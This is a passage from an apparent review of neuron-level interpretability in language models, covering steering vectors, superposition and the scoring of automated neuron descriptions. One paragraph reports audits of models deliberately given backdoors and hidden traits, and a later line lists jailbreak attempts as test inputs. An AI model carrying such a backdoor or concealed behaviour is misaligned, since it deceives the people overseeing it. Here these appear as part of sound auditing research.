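A vector that reliably produces a behaviour when added at one length may mean something different at other lengths. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on the length at which it is added. At one length it steers the model only towards answering with negative sentiment, and at each of three other lengths it steers the model towards a different one of the remaining tasks.

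The result challenges the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents concepts as directions. In a common version, a longer vector in the same direction means more of the same concept, and adding two vectors combines their concepts. Hewitt also found a counterexample to the second part by training two vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

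A toy example shows how ordinary neurons in later layers could make this happen. Suppose that a push of strength s activates two later neurons:

P = ReLU(s − 1)

Q = ReLU(s − 3)

P adds its activation to a score for gloomy text. Q adds four times its activation to a score for French and subtracts three times its activation from the score for gloomy text.

| strength s | P | Q | gloomy score | French score |
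|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

At a strength of 2 the vector seems to mean "gloomy", and at 4 it seems to mean "French". A researcher who tried only one strength would give it a wrong or incomplete label.

One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial. He optimised them to have this property, whereas training shaped a neuron's output vector to help the model predict text. Hewitt replies that other common steering vectors, such as differences between average activations, aren't clearly more natural, and he invites critics to define "natural" in a way that excludes his examples. For neurons, one reasonable definition counts only the values that a neuron takes on real text. Within this range, most of the later units that Ahmad and colleagues followed responded roughly in proportion to changes in a neuron's activation. Hewitt also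 accepts that some directions may behave linearly in some contexts.

His result is therefore weak evidence that neurons normally change meaning with strength, but it is a strong reason not to assume that their meaning stays the same. This is a particular problem for the Persona Library because its strongest pushes are far outside most neurons' likely range. Even if neuron 271 leads to "smallpox virus" at 1.25, it could lead to something quite different at 0.1.

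Testing several strengths gives a fairer picture and shows how much harm the intervention does. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews a comparison of steering methods in which stronger steering always made models worse at following instructions. In later layers, stronger steering made the intended concept more prominent. In earlier layers, the concept became more prominent at first and then less so, so a weak result can come from pushing too hard. The comparison didn't test whether unrelated concepts also appeared.

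### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

A neuron's activation could be used to detect a type of text, and its output vector could be used to steer the model. Shone and Dunlap tested both uses in open models without training anything new. They selected neurons with either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, using the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions, and readings of the output vectors from a tool called the J-lens.

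The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is a respectable result for neurons that nobody trained for the task. Classifiers can combine many signals, whereas a single neuron may respond to only some kinds of harmful text. We would expect the neurons to do worse if harmful text is a category that people find useful but no single neuron responds to all of it.

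Shone and Dunlap found that the output vectors of the neurons they chose steered the models about as well as trained methods did. They selected the neurons by apparent function rather than by testing hundreds of thousands of vectors and keeping the best, a search that could be expected to find a useful vector anyway. The result is therefore evidence that information about a neuron's inputs and outputs helps predict what pushing it will do. It doesn't show that the model uses those neurons to produce the same behaviour without steering.

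A neuron's output also seems to keep roughly the same meaning across most layers. Shone and Dunlap found this in their companion article by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. Without this stability, a researcher would have to interpret the same direction again at every layer.

They then compared neurons before and after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a purpose, in models that researchers had deliberately given hidden flaws. Some had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Others behaved badly in general after training on a narrow set of bad examples, or had picked up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs never mentioned it. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, and found that looking at neurons helped an auditor discover the hidden behaviours. If this holds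 more widely, researchers could interpret a base model's neurons once and use many of the same labels to investigate its fine-tuned versions.

### Combining a push with a removal

Together, a push and a removal can test whether a neuron is able to influence a behaviour and whether the model relies on it to do so. Both tests need to use the same prompts and measure the same behaviour, and the push should stay within the neuron's natural range. The possible results are:

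| push | removal | most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| strengthens the behaviour | weakens it | the neuron normally contributes to the behaviour on these prompts |
| strengthens the behaviour | changes nothing | the neuron can contribute, but it is inactive here or other components make up for its loss |
| changes nothing | weakens the behaviour | the neuron already contributes as much as it can, or removing it causes more general damage |
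| changes nothing | changes nothing | the neuron has little influence here, or later layers hide it in both cases |

The first result is the most convincing, particularly if the effects grow steadily between the two values and other abilities stay intact. Even then, the neuron may be one of many contributors. It can pass both tests without being necessary or sufficient for the behaviour.

Multiplying a neuron's activation by a negative number removes its contribution and adds the opposite. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread used this method on learned features instead of neurons. They collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions, and in each group only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, for example, three features all appeared to relate to blue. Because multiplying has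 no effect on an inactive feature, it is a better test of what the model uses on that prompt than a push that ignores the feature's activation. However, the result doesn't show how much of the effect comes from losing the original contribution and how much comes from adding its opposite.

A follow-up on neuron 271 in Qwen3-8B would begin with the texts that activate it. If these are about infectious diseases, the researchers could predict that removing the neuron makes words such as "smallpox" less likely in those texts, and that setting it to a high value within its natural range makes such words more likely in other texts. If the neuron fires mainly in recipes, they would have to explain why a neuron that helps the model write about food can also make it introduce itself as a virus.

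## Does a neuron that fires on unrelated texts have one function?

If neuron 271 fired on both recipes and articles about smallpox, it might have two functions, or it might have one that is hard to see from the texts. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, promotes "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel writer. For several years, most researchers expected such neurons to have several functions. Theory suggested that networks would benefit from mixing unrelated things in one neuron, and researchers studying a small language model found neurons that seemed to do so. In October and November 2026, several researchers argued that arbitrary mixtures are rare in larger models, although they did not all measure the same thing.

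### Why a network might share its neurons

Language contains far more features, such as subjects, names and patterns, than a model has neurons, but most of them are absent from any given text. If two independent features each appear in half of all texts, they appear together in 25% of them. If each appears in only 5% of texts, they appear together in 0.25%, a hundred times less often. Two rare features can therefore share a neuron and seldom interfere with each other.

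The shared neuron's activation doesn't show which feature is present, but other neurons can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose four neurons represent six subjects, each by a different pair: French (1 and 2), tennis (3 and 4), recipes (1 and 3), law (2 and 4), chemistry (1 and 4) and poetry (2 and 3). A later neuron can detect French by calculating ReLU(neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 1), and five others can detect the remaining subjects in the same way.

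| subject of the text | neuron 1 | neuron 2 | neuron 3 | neuron 4 | detectors that fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | French |
| recipes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | recipes |
| French and tennis | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | all six |

Neuron 1 fires on French, recipes and chemistry, and nobody could work out its role from those texts alone. The scheme works as long as each text has only one subject. When two appear together, detectors for absent subjects also fire. Subjects appear together in about 3.3% of texts if each independently appears in 5% of them. The scheme is useless if each appears in half, because subjects then appear together in 89% of texts.

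Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that networks can learn such codes by themselves. They trained very small networks to compress a list of feature values, x, into a shorter list, h, and then restore the original:

h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that represents one feature, and b is a list of fixed offsets. When all five features were usually present, a network with two dimensions kept only the two most important. It kept more of them when the features were rare. With five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, their directions formed a regular pentagon.

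The ReLU lets the network represent more features than it has dimensions. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so if one feature has the value 1 and all the directions have length 1, its two neighbours wrongly receive 0.31 and the other two features receive −0.81. The ReLU turns the negative values into zero, and a small negative offset can remove the 0.31. Without the ReLU, the interference always increases the loss by more than the extra features reduce it.

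The numbers in h count as neurons only if a nonlinear function acts on each one, so Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to h and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. When the features were common, the neurons tended to represent one feature each. As the features became rarer, more neurons represented several. But these networks only had to copy their input, which doesn't require the added ReLU, whereas a language model needs its neurons to compute something. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

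They also found that a small network could calculate absolute values in superposition. A later toy model appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* attributes the model's good performance to an accident of the set-up, which mixed a little of the other inputs into each target. Without the mixing, the advantage disappeared. The toy models are therefore good evidence that networks can store rare features in superposition, but weaker evidence that neurons compute in superposition.

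### The one-layer model

The best-known evidence from a language model comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron fired on academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server).

To find out whether such neurons were typical, one of the researchers rated a mixture of neurons and learned features without knowing which were which. The rating, which had a maximum of 14 according to Cammarata, depended on how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the texts that activated the unit and the tokens the unit promoted. He looked at examples from 11 equal bands between zero and the unit's maximum activation, because many neurons seem to have one meaning when a rater sees only their strongest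 examples. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form any hypothesis about it.

The small sample of 162 neurons and features and the use of a single rater are unlikely to explain a median of zero, but the choice of model might. The model's 512 neurons had to represent text as varied as Korean and web traffic, whereas one layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 28 times as many neurons and can use the outputs of earlier layers.

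Bricken and colleagues also found subjects that the model represented without having a neuron for them. One learned combination of activations responded strongly to Hebrew and raised the logits of Hebrew characters. The researchers found no neuron with Hebrew among its strongest examples, and the most similar neuron had a correlation of only 0.1 with the combination, as would be expected under superposition. The pattern does not seem to come from the sparse autoencoder itself, although its purpose is to find combinations that are rarely active. When the researchers trained one on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, the only features they could interpret were those that responded to single tokens.

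### Mixtures without superposition

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D. Only one situation occurs at a time, and each has its own correct next token.

| the neuron fires on | prediction when it fires | prediction when it doesn't | average loss |
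|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B, C or D, equally likely | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 |
| A and B | A or B, equally likely | C or D, equally likely | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The mixed neuron gives better predictions even if A and B have nothing in common, because partial information about all four situations helps more than certainty about one. The network never recovers whether A or B is present, so this is not superposition. The researchers also ruled out superposition by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable.

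*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three more possibilities. A network might have a separate dimension for each feature, but in directions that don't line up with its neurons. For example, if "cat" sets two neurons to (0.7, 0.7) and "car" sets them to (0.7, −0.7), the two features don't interfere, yet each neuron responds to both. A network might also represent features nonlinearly, or represent things as combinations of parts without having distinct features.

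So finding a mixed neuron doesn't establish that a network uses superposition. Equally, disproving superposition wouldn't establish that each neuron has one function.

### The choice of texts

Whether a neuron seems to have one function also depends on the text used to study it. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that explanations of neurons change with the dataset, a finding Shone and Dunlap cite among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons.

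If a neuron responds equally strongly to tennis and contract law, its strongest examples will all be about tennis in a collection of sports reports and about contracts in a collection of court rulings. Two researchers, each using one of these collections, could then give the neuron different labels, and each label would fit every text that researcher saw.

A varied collection reduces the problem, but a rare function can still go unnoticed. If 1% of a neuron's firings belong to a second function, 20 firings drawn at random will miss it 82% of the time. If the share is 10%, they will miss it 12% of the time.

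testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises this objection to the recent work at Goodfire. Interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate what models do in unfamiliar situations, so an explanation that fits only ordinary text would miss much of the point. The post proposes tests on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, random nonsense, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and attempts to bypass a model's safety training. A neuron that has one job in ordinary text could have another in any of these.

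Part of the sorting can happen inside the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A neuron in an expert that receives mostly chemistry will look like a chemistry neuron. inneratom-ai tested this in two such models by grouping the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, which suggests that much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. It has not yet run the check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model that Tigges and colleagues studied. In that model, a token's identity has much less influence on which expert receives it.

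### The 90% estimate

Cammarata estimates that about nine in ten poles in Qwen3-32B, which has no router, have one main function, though many also have minor extensions of it. Roughly 7% have two related functions, and he and his colleagues can't yet explain the remaining 2% to 4%. He reports roughly similar results for mixture-of-experts models. He says an automated study he began at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, and he attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models.

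The answer depends largely on whether one counts weak activations. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that responds more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone who looked only at strong activations would give each neuron a single narrow label, but including the weak ones would make it possible to describe the *Titanic* neuron as having either one broad function or a main function and several minor ones. In the sets he has examined more closely, counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, but he notes that these samples are fairly small.

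Some neurons seem to have a second function only because of the limits of the tool used to study them. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to fire in unrelated places, but it was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next. The tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text. Searching harder for a connection between texts can therefore make a neuron seem to have one function. Sometimes that conclusion is right, but a determined researcher can also find connections that the model doesn't use.

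If 90 poles in a random sample of 100 were clean, the true share would be between about 83% and 94%. Disagreement over which poles count as clean could change the figure much more. To estimate that effect, several people would have to label the same poles independently. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and advises against treating the number as precise. He included it because early readers wanted at least a rough figure.

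Counting poles instead of whole neurons also makes neurons look cleaner. If 90% of poles are clean, meaning they have one function, and a neuron's two poles are independent, both will be clean in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons. Even those neurons may have two functions, one for each pole. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks often stored two features as exact opposites along one direction, and if a gated neuron did the same, Cammarata's method could count it as two clean poles. Counting poles separately is reasonable if the aim is to explain each firing, because the sign shows which function applies.

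### How a neuron could grow into a mixture

Cammarata also attributes the odd mixtures that remain to a process he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron develops, it starts to detect things related to what it already detects, so the final mixture looks arbitrary even though each step makes sense. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

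If superposition is the explanation, a network with too few neurons should use the same neuron for unrelated things, whereas on Cammarata's account its neurons should cover broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. He tested this with image networks based on InceptionV1, an older image classifier that supplied some of the original examples of polysemanticity, including a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. ("Neuron" here means one of the network's feature maps, not an MLP unit.) He trained versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size, with coarser categories in the smaller ones.

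He also changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, while keeping the network's size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that he could easily interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. If the neurons had been hard to interpret because there were too few of them, a change that added none should not have fixed the problem. This is good evidence that superposition was the wrong explanation for that network, but weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent far more than an image classifier does and whose neurons don't have a fixed list of categories to match.

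The most striking example of superposition in the original network was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, which seemed to spread a car feature over several dog neurons. This would count as storage only if later neurons recovered the car feature from the combination, and Cammarata now says that none does. He knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. The Hebrew combination in the one-layer language model comes closer because it has a measurable effect on Hebrew tokens. It shows that several neurons can jointly represent a subject, but not that the model packed unrelated subjects together to save space.

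The growth account also has a weakness, because relatedness doesn't carry over from one end of a chain to the other. "iy" is related to "diy" and "diy" to "do it yourself", but a neuron that fires on both the name "Priya" and advice on home repairs is still hard to interpret for anyone who doesn't know its history. With enough intermediate steps, a person could connect almost any two subjects. To rule this out, researchers would have to give raters random pairs of subjects alongside real ones and compare how often they find a plausible chain. In a stricter test, researchers would save copies of a model throughout training and predict a neuron's next offshoot from the earlier copies before looking at the later ones. Cammarata did watch neurons grow, and reports that the pattern held everywhere he looked, including in the least legible neurons he could find in a retrained InceptionV1.

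### Grouping firings by their causes and effects

Tigges and colleagues avoid some of these judgements by looking at the circuits around a neuron before they look at the texts. For each of the neuron's important firings, they trace which earlier components caused it and which later components used its output. They then group firings with similar circuits into "modes". Whether two texts belong to the same mode therefore depends on how the model handles them, regardless of whether they look alike or share a subject.

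In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The others had only a few important modes. One example is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but conclude that a neuron's important firings have a small set of functions.

This is a better test of function than comparing texts, because it accounts for how the model uses the neuron. But researchers still have to decide how similar two circuits must be to be grouped together. A threshold that is too loose would merge different functions, and one that is too strict would split a single function into many. For the "John" neuron, the method might find two modes, since different components presumably identify the hacking tool and the Gospel. It might instead find one, if the shared output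 outweighs the different causes.

Weighting modes by their causal effect also gives little weight to rare or weak functions. This is sensible for explaining a model's typical output, and weak activations do seem to matter less, since zeroing the weakest 92.2% of expert activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. It is less suitable for studying rare behaviour, because a function that appears once in a million tokens would barely affect the loss.

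### Two concepts at once

Shone and Dunlap accept that neurons fire on many unrelated texts, and they examined what each firing adds to the residual stream. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

A low rate of mixed contributions is evidence against one pole serving several features, and not just a result of rare features seldom coinciding. Each pole has only one output vector. If neuron 1 in the invented network served French, recipes and chemistry, it would write a mixture of all three whenever it fired, and later layers would have to cancel the parts that didn't apply.

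The "John" neuron fits this picture, since it fails the test of coherent inputs but could pass the test of a single causal role.

The figure depends on the J-lens, which translates output vectors into readable concepts. If a neuron wrote a mixture of dozens of faint concepts, the mixture might look like noise instead of two clear concepts, so a low count of double contributions can't by itself rule out every form of superposition. The figure also counts cases, not neurons, so it can't be compared with Cammarata's 90% as if both measured the share of clean neurons.

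### Compression in the stream instead of the neurons

In Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, the case against superposition is partly theoretical. Linsefors believes that a typical well-trained model, working close to its full capacity, does compress extra features into almost perpendicular directions, but in the residual stream and not in the MLP neurons. She gives four reasons:

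- superposition everywhere would produce too much interference
- the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do
- correcting the resulting errors would probably cost more than it saved
- VPD, a method from Goodfire that divides a model's weights into subcomponents, finds fewer active subcomponents in the MLPs than there are neurons

Llama 3.1 8B illustrates why the stream is under more pressure. Each MLP layer has 3.5 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, but all the layers write to the same stream, so together they have 112 neurons for every stream dimension. The fourth reason is the only one based on direct measurement, and it depends on VPD's accuracy. VPD's count will be too low if it merges several small functions into one subcomponent or misses rare ones.

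*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) provides a real example of interference in the stream. The study trained a one-layer model with a 256-dimensional stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. After the token "IN", the direct path from input to output gives its strongest support to "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection only makes predictions worse. The study explains it as a side effect of compression, because the model can't set the strength of each token pair separately when all pairs pass through 256 dimensions.

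The same study's findings about the stream agree with Linsefors's view, but its premise about neurons does not. It assumes that neurons are polysemantic and replaces them with learned features before the analysis begins.

Compression in the stream could also explain why clean neurons have messy weak activations. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016, positive or negative. If a neuron reads one feature while 50 unrelated features of the same strength are present, their combined interference would typically be about √50 × 0.016 ≈ 0.11, compared with 1 for the feature it reads. The neuron would then fire strongly on its own subject and weakly on a wide range of others, without having any function in them. In that case, leaving weak activations out of an audit removes noise, but it would remove evidence if the model uses them.

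Language models store more facts than they have neurons, but this doesn't refute Linsefors, because storing them doesn't require neurons to mix unrelated things. If each fact used a different set of ten neurons out of 100, there would be about 17 trillion possible sets, and every neuron could still have a simple label, as with the arithmetic neurons that each promote a range of results. Some researchers might call this superposition too, because the model represents more facts than it has neurons. That depends on whether a fact counts as a feature or as a combination of features. Linsefors doubts that superposition is a very useful concept in practice.

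### Where the claims conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different criteria. Bricken and colleagues call a neuron that fires on citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text polysemantic because its inputs are unrelated. Shone and Dunlap deny only that such neurons usually add unrelated concepts, not that they are common. Tigges and colleagues allow a neuron to have several functions as long as they are few and identifiable. All three positions could be true of the same neuron.

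Elhage and colleagues and Cammarata disagree about why a neuron combines particular features. In Elhage and colleagues' theory, a network can put features together simply because they rarely coincide, in which case the grouping reveals little about what they mean. Their toy networks grouped some features more readily than others, such as those that never occur together, but these need not be related in meaning. Cammarata says that the grouping almost always reflects a relationship between the features. If he is right, a researcher who understands part of what a neuron does has a good chance of working out the rest. Otherwise, each part has to be discovered separately. Bricken and colleagues' example with four situations remains a problem for his account even if superposition is rare, because it shows another way that a network can benefit from combining unrelated things. However, the example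 involves only one neuron, and a model with hundreds of thousands may have less need to combine them.

The gap between a median score of 0 and an estimate of 90% is also too large for definitions alone to explain, but nobody yet knows what caused it. The model, the rater, the tools and the treatment of weak activations all changed between the two studies. Researchers could usefully apply the 2023 rating method, including its blind rater and 11 bands of activation, to random neurons from Qwen3-32B. They could also apply Cammarata's tools to the old one-layer model. If the one-layer model's neurons still looked meaningless, the improvement would have come mainly from the models, and if they became clear, researchers would have underestimated them in 2023. inneratom-ai is preparing its own labelling study to test the 90% figure.

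## Can a written description predict a neuron's behaviour?

A label such as "responds to the *Titanic*" predicts which texts will activate the neuron, so researchers can test it. Since 2023 they have used language models to write and check such descriptions, which makes it practical to cover every neuron in a model. The latest descriptions are good at distinguishing texts that strongly activate a neuron from unrelated texts. Earlier ones often failed to distinguish activating texts from similar texts that don't activate the neuron. A description of the texts that activate a neuron can also leave out the neuron's effect on the output.

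### From activations to a score

The usual procedure comes from OpenAI, where Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL. It has four steps:

1. Run a large collection of text through the model and keep the passages that activate the neuron most.
2. Show some of these passages, with the activations marked, to a language model called the explainer, which writes a short description.
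3. Give the description and some further passages to a second model, the simulator, which guesses the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Compare the guesses with the real activations.

The score is the correlation between the two:

score = Σ(s − s̄)(a − ā) / √(Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(a − ā)²)

Here a is the real activation at a token, s is the simulator's guess, and ā and s̄ are their averages over all the tokens. A score of 1 means that the guesses rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means that they are no help. Here is an invented neuron with two candidate descriptions:

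| token | real activation | guess from "French place names" | guess from "words to do with France" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| café | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| closed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **score** | | **0.82** | **0.98** |

For the first description, the top of the fraction is 48 and the bottom is √(48 × 72) ≈ 58.8, which gives a score of about 0.82. The description misses "café" altogether but still scores above 0.8, the level at which OpenAI considered a description to account for most of a neuron's strongest behaviour.

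OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons had a description scoring at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were "not very interesting". The average score was 0.151. GPT-4, which wrote the descriptions, was partly responsible for the low scores. People wrote better descriptions, and GPT-4's scores improved when it had to think of counterexamples and revise its descriptions. A low score can therefore mean either that the neuron has no simple function or that GPT-4 missed it.

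### Every neuron in Llama 3.1

A year later, in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation Transluce described both poles of all 458,752 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, at a cost of about 4.6 cents per neuron. For each pole, they collected the passages that activated it most strongly from a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text, had the explainer write 25 descriptions, and kept the one with the highest score. The simulator predicted activations on passages that the explainer had not seen, 20 chosen for strong activations and 5 at random.

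Trying many descriptions helps because a single attempt can go badly wrong. Choi and colleagues list five descriptions of one neuron in the last layer, with scores from 0.01 to 0.86. The worst were vague remarks about technical terms and official documents. A description based on mentions of stability and reliability scored 0.08. The best listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". The neuron seems to respond to spelling, but the explainer had wrongly relied on the meanings of some of the words.

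On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert spent 3.6 minutes per neuron and tried about three descriptions for each, while the automated method tried 25, so the comparison is weak evidence of which is better at interpreting neurons.

The absolute scores also depend heavily on the simulator. Choi and colleagues had trained their simulator on descriptions like the ones it was used to score. When they switched to a general-purpose model, the same descriptions scored 0.38 and the human-written ones 0.34. They warn that a trained simulator may learn links between descriptions and activations that a person reading the description would never see. Even a score of 0.61 is modest, since for a single neuron it would mean that the simulator's guesses account for about 37% of the variation in activation (0.61²).

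Describing both poles of a neuron sometimes showed that they were related. For example, one neuron activated most negatively on passages about the Pacific Northwest and most positively on phrases such as "east coast". However, Choi and colleagues sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to explain depended on weaker activations, which their descriptions don't cover.

### What a high score can hide

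Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested OpenAI's best descriptions more strictly. They drew 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8 and treated each as two claims, that the neuron fires on everything the description covers and nothing else, and that the model uses the neuron to carry the concept.

To check the first claim, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit each description, put them into sentences and recorded whether the neuron fired. They also collected phrases on which the neuron did fire and asked GPT-3.5 whether the description covered them.

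| measure | meaning | average |
|---|---|---|
| precision | share of phrases fitting the description that activated the neuron | 0.64 |
| recall | share of activating phrases that fitted the description | 0.50 |
| F1 | the two combined | 0.56 |

About a third of the activations that the descriptions predicted did not happen, and the descriptions missed half of the activations that did happen. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". One for four-digit years fired on 1959 but not on 2003, and one for reflexive pronouns fired on "themselves" but not on "herself".

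The recall figure may understate how well the descriptions work, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, however weak. If weak activations are mostly noise, a description shouldn't have to account for them. But the same rule inflates the precision figure. A phrase counted as a success if the neuron responded even slightly to one of its tokens, and the neuron still failed to do so 36% of the time.

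How can a description with a score above 0.8 be this inaccurate? Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used five passages with strong activations and five random ones. The strong ones all contain "2000", so the description looks right. It loses marks only if a random passage happens to contain "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of finding at least one among five is

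1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

The description would almost always get a perfect score, even though the neuron doesn't respond to half of what the description covers. Choi and colleagues' scoring, which uses 20 strongly activating passages and 5 random ones, has the same flaw.

Descriptions in English can also be vague, which makes them hard to prove wrong. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'". That could mean only words that begin with "an", or words with any negative prefix, such as "un" or "in". Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium, though it would be harder to read.

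### Do the descriptions pick out neurons the model uses?

To test the second claim, Huang and colleagues swapped activations between prompts. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If certain neurons encode the year, then copying their activations from that prompt into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001 there too.

The researchers tested descriptions about numbers, verbs, times and places, which together covered about 80,000 neurons. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. In each layer, they ranked the neurons by how well a description of the concept was supposed to fit them, then swapped the top 1%, the top 6%, and increasing shares up to the whole layer.

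On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by descriptions of numbers had more effect than random ones, but far less than neurons that Huang and colleagues chose by a simple comparison of activations on relevant and irrelevant tokens. In the first layer, the top fifth of neurons ranked by this comparison accounted for 80% of the effect. Relevant neurons therefore existed, but selecting by description missed them.

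Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping one neuron changed the answer, and concluded that individual neurons are not the best unit for explaining what a model does. That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports, because a neuron that supplies a tenth of the evidence for "2001" would fail a test that requires the answer to change, yet "raises the logits of years" could still describe it accurately. The comparison with random neurons is stronger evidence against OpenAI's descriptions, because it shows that they were nearly useless for deciding which neurons to edit.

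### The missing half of the description

These descriptions fall short partly because they cover only what activates a neuron, not the effect it has. In an example OpenAI gave in 2023, a neuron that fires on full stops could be signalling to later layers that a capital letter is likely next, or it could be helping to count sentences. "Fires on full stops" is correct in both cases. Likewise, the automated description of the "John" neuron never mentions "John".

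*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature whose function is unclear from its inputs or its outputs alone. The feature responds mainly to sentences about business and competition, and it promotes words related to war. Together, these suggest that it helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

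They tried two ways of describing a neuron's output that need little compute. One lists the tokens whose unembedding vectors best match the neuron's output vector. The other forces the neuron's activation to a high value on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose logits change most. In both cases, an explainer turns the list into a description.

They then tested descriptions of 2,560 randomly chosen neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For the inputs, a model wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five produced the higher average activation:

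| source of the description | neurons passing the input test |
|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues' descriptions | 89.8% |
| a simpler description of the strongest passages | 85.6% |
| tokens whose logits change when the neuron is forced up | 74% |
| tokens matching the output vector | 71.2% |

An uninformative description would pass about half the time, so even the lists of output tokens reveal something about the inputs.

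To test descriptions against a neuron's outputs, Gur-Arieh and colleagues artificially raised the neuron's activation while the model continued openings such as "I think". They did the same with two random neurons and asked a judge which of the three sets of texts matched the description. On this test, unlike the input test, descriptions based on output tokens beat those based on inputs. Combining the two kinds of evidence generally worked best, although Choi and colleagues' descriptions still scored slightly higher on the input test, for which their selection process had optimised them. Because the output test artificially raises activations, it may not reflect what neurons normally do.

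### Putting the guesses back into the model

The strongest results so far come from Tigges and colleagues, who used AI agents that run experiments on a neuron before describing it. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a judge that saw only the description could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

Random text makes this test easy. Take a neuron that fires only on Colorado, and give it the overly broad description "places in the American West". The judge predicts that the neuron will fire whenever a passage mentions such a place. In these invented figures, half of the passages in each test are about Colorado:

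| the other half | share mentioning the American West | judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| random text | 2% | 99% |
| passages about Utah and Wyoming | 100% | 50% |

The description is nearly perfect by the first test but worthless by the second. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in the older scores. Accuracy on a balanced test can also mislead when strong activations are rare. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is right 95% of the time, both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't, the judge will raise more than 50 false alarms for every correct detection.

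The second result ties descriptions to ablation. Ablating a neuron raises the model's loss. Tigges and colleagues had a model simulate the neuron's activation at each token from the description, in passages where the neuron is highly active, and used the simulated values in place of the missing ones. They measured

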